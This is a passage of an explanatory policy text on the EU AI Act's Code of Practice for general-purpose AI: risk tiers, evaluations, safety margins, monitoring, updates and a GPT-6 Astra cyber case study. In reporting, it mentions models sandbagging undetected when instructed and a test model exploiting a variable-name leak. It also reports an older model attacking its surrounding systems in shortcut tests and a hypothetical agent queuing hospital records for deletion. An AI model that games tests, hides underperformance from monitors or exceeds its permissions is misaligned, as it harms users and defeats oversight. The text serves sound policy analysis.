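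- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, by finding security flaws or automating the attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. The drafters were particularly concerned about long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

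The company must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. At this step, a signatory would consider the bias of a model that many employers use for recruitment.

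The company applies the Act's definition to decide which of these risks are systemic. The definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which could exclude many risks. For example, a fairly weak chatbot can also encourage emotional dependence, so a company could argue that this risk is not specific to the most capable models. It would have to document for the AI Office how it identified systemic risks.

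Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors that can lead to systemic risk. A propensity is what a model tends to do, such as discriminate or pursue power, rather than what it can do. The other factors include the model's access to tools, the number of its users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

### From scenarios to estimates

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how it might occur. The Code lets the company choose how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided both are appropriate. A scenario for harmful manipulation might describe a foreign intelligence agency using the model to hold long, friendly conversations with 200,000 undecided voters.

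The company then models the risk by setting out the steps that lead to the harm. The agency would have to create convincing accounts, choose its targets, keep the conversations going, avoid detection by the platform, and change people's votes. If the model makes the conversations almost free but doesn't help the agency avoid detection, detection may become the main obstacle. The company can use this analysis to decide what to test.

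It must also gather information that is not specific to the model, for example from research papers, incident databases, interviews with experts and tests of competitors' models. Evaluations then measure what the model itself can do or tends to do. The Code mentions several methods:

- question sets, benchmarks and practical tasks;
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing;
- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model;
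- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a problem so that they can study it;
- proxy evaluations, which use a harmless substitute when the real material is classified.

Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed test can miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

Finally, the company estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, either in numbers or in words. If it puts the yearly probability of a major attack at 1–3% and the damage at €1–5 billion, the expected loss is between €10 million and €150 million a year, a 15-fold range. The Code also accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical". These are reasonable where the evidence can't support numbers, but companies may rate the same risk differently, so the AI Office will have trouble comparing their estimates.

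### Standards for evaluations

Appendix 3 of the Code requires the evaluations in a full assessment to be scientifically rigorous. Each evaluation needs internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result).

Internal validity can fail in ordinary ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that only one was correct, but some interim versions inferred it from a variable name containing "single_true", and OpenAI retired the test.

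#### Drawing out the model's full abilities

A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the right tools, has too little time to reason, or refuses the task. The company must therefore use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out everything the model can do. This can include additional training, better prompts, more computation, and software that lets the model act as an agent. The testers must be able to draw out at least as much capability as the attackers in the scenario could, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use.

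The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. A model that succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A result from single attempts would badly understate the danger from an attacker who can try again.

The company must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). When a decision to release depends on safeguards, the evaluations must test those safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

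#### People, access and time

Evaluation teams need expertise both in testing models and in the risk itself. The Code treats any of the following as an indication of this expertise: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a well-regarded evaluation, or three years' work in the field. They also need adequate computing power and engineering support, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

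Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate time to design, debug, run and analyse evaluations for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, a shorter period doesn't automatically breach the Code, but a company that gave its testers five days for a new type of biological evaluation would have to explain why that was enough.

#### Independent external evaluators

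Besides running its own tests, the company must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially. An ordinary fee for the work probably doesn't create such dependence, but an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer might not count as independent. The company needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests.

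There are two exceptions. One is for a company that has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This can save a good deal of pointless work, for instance when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must:

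- present no materially different risk scenarios;
- score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk;
- have no known features that could materially increase the risk, such as weaker safeguards.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full process itself. But a company can also use a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, if it knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The company can therefore skip external evaluation of a new model by comparing it with an older one that was never externally evaluated.

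### Risk tiers, safety margins and the decision

A risk tier is a level of capability that determines which protections a model needs. The company sets its own tiers. They must be measurable, and for each risk there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company can also include propensities or risk estimates in the tiers. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four specified ones, it can use other criteria.

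A company can make a tier measurable by basing its threshold on human performance. OpenAI tests whether its models can find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. Its indicative threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. More advanced biological abilities may have no obvious human comparison. For a test that involves predicting how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI chose a preliminary threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says setting such a threshold is difficult.

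#### The safety margin

When the company compares its results with the tiers, it must add a safety margin in case the model's capabilities improve after the assessment, the assessment missed something, or the safeguards fail.

The Code has no formula for the margin. Suppose a company sets a tier at 50% on a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its new model solves 41%. Outsiders scored 8 percentage points higher with its previous model than its own testers did, and the company expects a planned set of tools to add another 5. The total is 54%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. METR's template framework (2025) also bases safety margins on the level of uncertainty, so a poorly understood risk would need a wider margin.

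#### Proceeding or stopping

A company may release a model only if it decides that each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable with the protections it has in place. A model that has reached a tier can still meet this condition. The same condition applies to developing the model further and to using it, so a company could have to stop training a model that it never intended to sell in its current form.

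If a risk is unacceptable or likely to become so soon, the company must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safety or security mitigations, and then repeat the risk identification, risk analysis and acceptance decision. It continues this cycle until the risks are acceptable or it gives up on the release.

### Safety mitigations

Commitment 5 requires mitigations that are appropriate and hold up well enough against people who try to defeat them. The Code's examples include:

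- removing harmful material from the training data;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model;
- giving access to vetted users first and to others gradually;
- tools that let other companies reduce the risks in their own products;
- ways to make agents safer, such as identifying them to the systems they deal with.

Companies usually combine several of these. If refusals stop 95% of harmful requests and a filter stops 95% of the rest, one request in 400 gets through. An attacker who made 400 independent attempts would then have about a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the layers are not independent, since a disguised request that gets past the model's refusals may get past the filter too. The company therefore also needs to detect repeated attempts and block the accounts behind them.

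The right combination depends on how the company releases the model. It can monitor and filter a model that runs on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer count on filters or refusals, so it has to rely much more on limits in the model's own capabilities.

### The Model Report

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The Report must contain:

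- a description of the model, how the company trained it, how people use it or are likely to use it, and how the company intends it to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation);
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold;
- how the company made the decision, including any influence from outsiders;
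- the risk estimates, and a comparison of the risks with and without the protections;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, how the company ran them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the safety mitigations and their limitations, and the security measures;
- reports from external evaluators, or the reasons for having none;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months;
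- any developments that could change the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient way to train models.

The random samples are a useful check on the company. If the average score on a dangerous task is low, the samples may show whether the model lacked the ability, refused the task, or hit a software error. The AI Office can ask for more of them.

The Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately provides an interim report with its justification for release and the changes to the risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore receive most of the test results three weeks after the public gets the model. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the Report before release.

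Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy. Signatories publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

### Cyber offence: the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how such a decision can work. The public system card covers many of the same topics as the company's Model Report to the AI Office, but is a separate document. OpenAI's risk levels come from its own Preparedness Framework, which may differ from the Framework it gave the AI Office.

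#### The tier and the scenarios

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

To assess misuse by malicious actors, OpenAI used three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions. For each, it considered whether Astra reduced the skill, time, money or effort an attacker would need. It separately considered cyber harm that the model might cause by acting without authorisation. This risk overlaps with loss of control, so one analysis can cover two of the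 Code's specified risks.

#### The evaluations

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then gathered more evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra's training data included some old flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

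In other tests, the results were as follows.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
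| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack tasks at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests. OpenAI's own experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and let it work with up to 64 subagents. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

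The evidence was mixed. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. One browser and one operating system are also fewer than the "many" systems in OpenAI's first condition. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A safety margin is meant to allow for this kind of uncertainty, and OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its safeguards while it was still unsure whether Astra met the threshold.

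#### The safeguards and the decision

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The main ones were:

- Refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Monitoring for misuse. Classifiers scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a second model, which can block the answer.
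- Restricted access. Vetted defenders can apply for a more permissive version, Daybreak Blue. With it, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved creating a demonstration exploit, compared with 2.4% without it.
- Monitoring of the model itself. Another system checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause some tasks if the model seems to exceed its instructions. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

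Four private organisations tried to jailbreak the safeguarded model, and none found a weakness that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI also placed tempting shortcuts in very hard hacking tasks to see whether Astra would misbehave on its own. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in these tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of them.

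OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a finding that makes the results harder to interpret: when testers instruct Astra to underperform in evaluations, it can do so without its monitors noticing. This is not evidence that Astra did so without being instructed. The finding matters little for the cyber tier, since Astra had already reached the Critical level, but more for the tests of good behaviour, because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use.

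OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal safeguards report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 19 working days after its first announcement. The dates do not show how long each group of evaluators had to work.

By the Code's standards, this example is fairly complete. It includes scenarios, a measurable threshold, outside testers and more safeguards before release. Two parts are less clear. First, the system card's section on cyber threats gives no probability for any of the three scenarios, although the Code would accept an estimate in words, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more information. Second, *Path to Astra* mentions no cyber level above Critical. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if Critical is also the top tier in the Framework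 that OpenAI gave the AI Office, the company needs to add another.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations that inform its assessment of Critical cyber capability from those included only for information. This should make it easier for outsiders to see which results bear on that assessment.

### How companies' published practice compares

Researchers have made broader comparisons, though mostly with documents from before the final Code. For *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the safety policies and model cards of more than a dozen companies for passages describing something similar to each measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

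This suggests that the drafters mostly built on practices that companies already claimed to use. But a relevant passage may not satisfy the whole measure, and companies may not follow their written policies. The researchers did not present their findings as an assessment of legal compliance.

In a stricter comparison, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave much lower scores. They assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 52%. Common weaknesses included the lack of quantitative limits on acceptable risk and of clear thresholds for pausing development.

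The two results are compatible, because the first study looked for any sign of a practice and the second graded its quality. A low score in the second study does not necessarily mean a company breached the Code. For example, the Code does not require a company to express acceptable risk as a number. Vague thresholds for pausing are a more serious problem for a signatory than the lack of a number, because the Code requires signatories to stop if they find a risk unacceptable.

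### Should companies set their own tiers?

One objection to this system is that the company that wants to release a model also decides how much danger is acceptable. Under commercial pressure, it could set its tiers so high that its models never reach them, or move a tier when a model comes close. It also judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. It may be easier to be lenient there, because sufficiency is mostly a matter of judgement, whereas a measurable tier at least commits the company to a test.

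Signatories must explain to the AI Office why their risk tiers keep the risks acceptable, and record how and why they change the Framework. The AI Office sees the unredacted Frameworks of several competitors, so it can notice if one company's tiers are much laxer than the rest. It can also reject a signatory's reasoning, since following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act.

There is also a practical case for letting companies set the thresholds first. Nobody yet knows the right threshold for most of these risks, as OpenAI's survey of 14 experts illustrates. A number written into the Code in July 2025 might already be useless, since Astra now gets a perfect score on a benchmark that OpenAI was still using to compare models this summer. Companies also sometimes apply their own tiers against their immediate interests. OpenAI, for example, declared that Astra had reached its Critical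 level even though the evidence was mixed, and accepted a delay.

But one company's restraint in one case is weak evidence of what a struggling competitor would do. The duty to justify tiers is an improvement on purely voluntary policies, but its value depends on whether the AI Office has the expertise and the will to challenge weak justifications. Timing is also a problem because the AI Office may receive the full Model Report only after release. If it then disagrees with the provider about an open-weight model, most of the damage may be irreversible.

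A common minimum would reduce the problem without fixing every threshold in advance. The AI Office already chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to help signatories apply the Code more consistently, according to the European Commission. The taskforce could agree on a lowest acceptable tier for each of the four specified risks and revise it as evaluations improve, and companies could still choose to be stricter.

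## Keeping the risk assessment up to date

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 less than three months after it released GPT-6 Astra. When versions follow each other this quickly, an assessment made before release soon describes a model that few people still use. Article 55 of the Act sets no schedule for repeating the assessment, and recital 114 adds only that providers should assess risks "continuously". The Code of Practice does set a schedule, but only its signatories have committed to it.

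### When a model's life begins

In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs beforehand do not count. Anything that the provider, or someone acting for it, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release. For example, a compressed version that runs on cheaper chips does not start a new lifecycle.

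The Commission expects providers to take ongoing measures throughout a model's lifecycle, and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The stricter duties for models with systemic risk usually start shortly after the lifecycle begins, when training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines do not settle how the concept applies to distillation, which they mention as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the smaller model has a large pre-training run of its own, it probably starts a new lifecycle.

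When another company makes large changes to a model, the Commission treats that company as a provider, on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as fine-tuning that uses little compute to remove a model's refusals.

Under the Code's glossary by Samwald and colleagues, signatories' risk assessments must consider together all the versions that make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. When a company compares two models, however, each version counts separately.

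### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and they may never release some models. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Pistillo is particularly concerned with companies that use their best models to design and train more capable ones, and considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use.

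There are several arguments that it does:

- The guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. A model that maintains the company's public chatbot might qualify because it is essential to a product for others, and one that screens job applicants in Dublin would probably qualify because it affects people's rights.
- Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes the company's own use in the EU, so an internal assistant in a Paris office might be enough.
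- The dangers do not all depend on a sale. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and recital 110 lists models that train other models among its examples of systemic risk.

Andrš (2026) takes this side in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

The arguments against are also substantial. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that only uses a model internally doesn't supply it to anyone. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, though a company that also uses its model for legal or personnel work could hardly claim this exclusion. Recital 97 itself leaves out purely internal processes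 that are not essential to a product and do not affect anyone's rights. For companies outside the EU, Article 2(1)(c) can apply if people in the EU use the output, but it refers to AI systems, not models.

The case for coverage is strongest when the model runs part of a commercial product and weakest when only researchers experiment with it. Using a model to build the next one falls in between, because the company's future products depend on that work but Article 2(8) seems to describe that stage. Pistillo points out that California's SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

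The rules are clearer for signatories. Their Frameworks must take into account the models they are developing or using, and they may continue to use a systemic-risk model only if its risks are acceptable. The Model Report must also describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But the Report is not due until release, so if a signatory first used a model internally for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the AI Office could wait that long for the details.

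### Lighter evaluations at trigger points

Between full assessments, a signatory runs lighter evaluations at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Framework. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute used to produce answers, or affordances (what the model's set-up allows it to do, such as using tools). The evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full assessment.

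A company might test a model on 400 automated hacking tasks every four weeks, after each 5% increase in training compute, and before adding any tool. It needs more than one kind of trigger because giving a model a web browser, for example, uses no training compute. Testing only after compute increases would miss that change, and testing only on a schedule could leave it unexamined for four weeks.

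The company also has to decide how large a change in the results should matter. If a model solves 30% of tasks on average and is tested twice, each time on 400 newly drawn tasks, chance can produce a difference of 6 percentage points between the two runs. Investigating every rise of 3 points would lead to many false alarms, but waiting for a rise of 15 points could miss steady growth. If the tests, the monitoring or incident reports suggest that the risk has changed, the company must widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

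### Monitoring after release

Post-market monitoring means gathering information about a model from its release until the provider withdraws it. The provider uses this information to decide whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. It must also use its best efforts to learn when its models might reach the next risk tier.

The Code's examples of methods include:

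- collecting feedback from users, offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, and paying people who find flaws;
- searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model;
- analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and recording breaches of the terms of use;
- reading the model's hidden chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers;
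- talking with affected groups, supporting outside research, and setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards.

Signatories must take these methods into account but do not have to use every one. If a company offers its own products based on the model, it must monitor the model in those products.

Monitoring can find problems that are too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10 million. A test of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 1% chance of including such a case. If the public has 50 million conversations with the model each day, it will do so in about five of them. A company that reviews a random 1% of these conversations would find its first case after about 20 days on average, and a filter that selects suspicious conversations could find one much sooner.

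Reading the chain of thought may become less useful. According to Uuk's summary of an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. It also wants to know how the two companies changed their risk assessments after their recent safety incidents.

The provider of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers, so public evidence such as malware and forum posts is much more important. The monitoring period also suits these models poorly, because a provider could argue that its duty ended when it stopped offering the download, even if thousands of people were still using their copies.

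### Free access for independent evaluators

A signatory must also let outsiders look for problems after release. Samwald and colleagues require it to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, for each systemic risk, to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Access includes the chain of thought where there is one. The signatory can provide access through an API, at its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights.

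The company publishes its criteria for selecting applicants, which can be stricter for the less protected version. It may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it cannot train models on their tests without express permission. The AI Office has separately discussed evaluators' qualifications and independence with experts at the workshop described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

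Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, either legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing what they find. A company could not sue them or close their accounts, for example. The protection applies as long as the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
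- do not intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The limit gives the company time to fix a flaw but prevents it from suppressing an embarrassing result. However, the Code sets no minimum number of evaluators and gives them no evident way to enforce the promise themselves.

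### When an update is due

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Examples include new tools, further training, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and the discovery of better evaluation methods. An incident with a competitor's similar model can be enough. Each update requires a full assessment like the one done before release.

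| Situation | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Something has undermined the Model Report's justification | Reassess the risks and update the Report | Within a reasonable time after learning of it |
| A deliberate change to the model undermines the justification | Reassess the risks and update the Report | Before the change goes live |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated Report | At least every six months |
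| The company has confirmed an updated Report | Give the AI Office access | Five business days |
| The Framework, or compliance with it, may no longer be adequate | Assess the Framework | On having reasonable grounds to think so, and in any case every 12 months from release |
| The company has confirmed an updated Framework | Give the AI Office access | Five business days |

The rule on deliberate changes does not require a full assessment for every software patch. A patch that blocks a new jailbreak, for example, normally strengthens the justification for accepting the risks, so the company can release it immediately. Requiring a full assessment before every change would leave users exposed to known flaws for longer.

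The six-month rule has three exceptions. The company does not need to update the Report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last Report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk.

A company can complete an update before the AI Office sees it. For example, a company that confirmed an update on a Wednesday and launched the new version on Thursday would have until the following Wednesday to send the update to the AI Office. The Code also lets signatories delay sending an update by up to 15 business days to make a release easier, on the same conditions as for the original Report.

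In a Framework assessment, the company first examines whether its processes suit its models, including those it expects to develop or use over the next 12 months. It then lists any cases in which it did not follow the Framework, explains why, and plans how to prevent it from happening again. The resulting Framework update must include a changelog, and so must every Model Report update.

### Lighter treatment for similarly safe models

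If a new model poses no materially greater risk of a given kind than its reference model, the company does not have to give evaluators free access or have the model independently evaluated before release. If this is true of every identified risk, the company also does not have to make the six-month updates or publish a summary of the Model Report.

A new model might be no better than its reference model at biology but much better at hacking. It would then qualify only for the biological risk. Where measurements are uncertain, the company must leave a wide enough safety margin.

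A model can lose this status because of a problem with its reference model. Suppose researchers discover that the reference model can give detailed help with a pathogen, and there are now reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. That model can no longer serve as a reference, and the company has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it skipped for the newer model.

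The six-month period does not seem to cover a model that loses the status because the model itself has changed. If the company gives the model a powerful new tool, the comparison with the reference model may immediately become invalid. The ordinary rule would then apply, and the company would have to finish the missing work before making the tool available.

Small increases in capability could also add up across generations, because the Code lets companies disregard minor increases and does not clearly prevent a similarly safe model from becoming the reference for the next one. If five successive models each scored 2 points higher on a hacking test than the one before, the last would score 10 points above the original. A careful company would compare every new model with the last one that outsiders had evaluated.

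### Who is responsible

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. Samwald and colleagues list four responsibilities: oversight by a board committee, ownership by the executives who run research and products, support and monitoring by a separate executive such as a chief risk officer, and assurance by internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate. Ownership includes managing the response to serious incidents, while support and monitoring includes conducting risk assessments.

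Keeping support and monitoring separate from research and products helps when a company has to decide whether a change is important enough to require an update. A head of product who wants to launch a tool next week has a reason to call the change minor. The Code does not specify who decides, but the executive responsible for support and monitoring would be a better choice than the head of product.

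Each of these people needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, because evaluations need chips that are also used for training and for serving paying customers. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include staff using internal reporting channels, staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

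The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how providers should interpret Commitment 8, focusing on the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules and compares them with best practices in other safety-critical industries. It then gives priorities for implementing them and a detailed checklist for dividing the responsibilities. The checklist should make it easier for the AI Office to compare companies, although a provider could still defend a different arrangement.

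### A calendar for one year

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on 1 March 2027. In the fourth month, it gives the model tools for browsing the web and running commands on customers' servers. In the seventh month, an agent built on the model queues a hospital's patient records for deletion after a customer tells it to free up disk space. A technician notices and cancels the deletion. This is a near miss, because a serious incident could have happened but did not. The deadlines in this example ignore public holidays.

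| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Releases the model, gives the AI Office the Model Report, and starts monitoring and free access for evaluators |
| Every four weeks | Runs automated tests |
| 3 May | Starts a full assessment of the model with the planned tools |
| 16 June | Decides that the risks are acceptable and confirms the updated Report |
| 21 June | Launches the tools and sends the Report, two days before the deadline |
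| 14 September | Learns of the near miss and switches off the server tool |
| 15 September | Starts another full assessment, reusing the biology results from June |
| 29 October | Confirms a second updated Report, which explains new limits on what agents can delete |
| 1 November | Switches the server tool back on with the new limits |
| 5 November | Sends the second update, on the last permitted day |
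| 12 November | Finishes an early Framework assessment and confirms changes to the Framework |
| 19 November | Gives the AI Office the new Framework, on the last permitted day |
| 1 March 2028 | Reaches the date for the annual Framework assessment |

The June update restarts the six-month period, so the next Report would have been due by 21 December instead of 1 September. The November update moves the date again, to 5 May 2028.

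The company does not have to report the near miss as a serious incident, because nobody came to serious harm, but it does have to consider what the near miss means for its earlier assessment. In June, the company assumed that agents would ask before deleting important files, so the near miss undermines the justification in the Model Report. The near miss also leads to the early Framework assessment, in which the company discovers that none of its trigger points covered changes to an agent's permissions.

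The Code does not clearly say whether an early Framework assessment restarts the 12-month period. On a literal reading it does not, so the company would need another in March, though it could reuse much of the work.

If the company had added no tools and had no near miss, and nothing else had changed, it might not have had to update its Model Report all year.

### Where the process can fail

Frequent, unannounced updates are a difficult case for these rules. Suppose a company has set a risk tier at 50% on a hacking test and requires a 10-point safety margin. Its model scores 30% at release, and a small update every two weeks adds 1 point. No single update looks material, but after 20 weeks the model scores 40% and has no room left before the safety margin. Under the six-month rule, the company would catch the change only about six weeks later. It could catch the change in time by comparing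 each version with the one in the last Model Report, not just with the previous version.

Such updates also make outside research less useful. Evaluators may not know which version they tested, and if they publish their findings six weeks later, the company may have already replaced that version three times.

Monitoring is also weak if it covers only the provider's own products. Suppose 5 million people use a provider's chatbot and 45 million use the same model through other firms' software. If the provider studies only the chatbot, it misses 90% of the users. Those users' experience is also likely to differ, since other firms may remove safeguards, add tools or let the model work for hours without supervision. The Code requires providers to monitor their own products but only recommends that they cooperate with the firms that build on their models. A provider can require incident reporting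 in its contracts with those firms, but customers may object to sharing their data, and people can download open weights without signing such a contract.

All of these rules also depend on the company's own judgement of what is material. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers make important choices about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without dictating them. For updates, this could mean asking companies to list the changes they considered immaterial, with a reason for each. The AI Office could then check a sample, which would be less work than reassessing every version.

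According to Uuk, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, say in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluations, in which independent experts work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027 and suggests that access could include internal-only models, internal deployment logs and incident records. Evaluators could then see unannounced updates and internal use that are not visible through an API. The Commission has not decided who would judge the evaluators' qualifications, or on what grounds a company could redact their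 findings or delay publication.

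## Protecting the model and its infrastructure from theft and attack

Evaluators with the same access to a model as employees may find problems that others would miss, but each additional person with such access could leak the model. Under the Code, signatories should therefore consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access and take suitable precautions.

Article 55(1)(d) of the Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection for both the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". Recital 115 suggests protecting algorithms, servers and datasets as well as model weights. Commitment 6 of the Code gives signatories a procedure focused on theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Jailbreaks mostly come under Commitment 5, along with refusals and filters.

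### Why stolen weights undo most other protections

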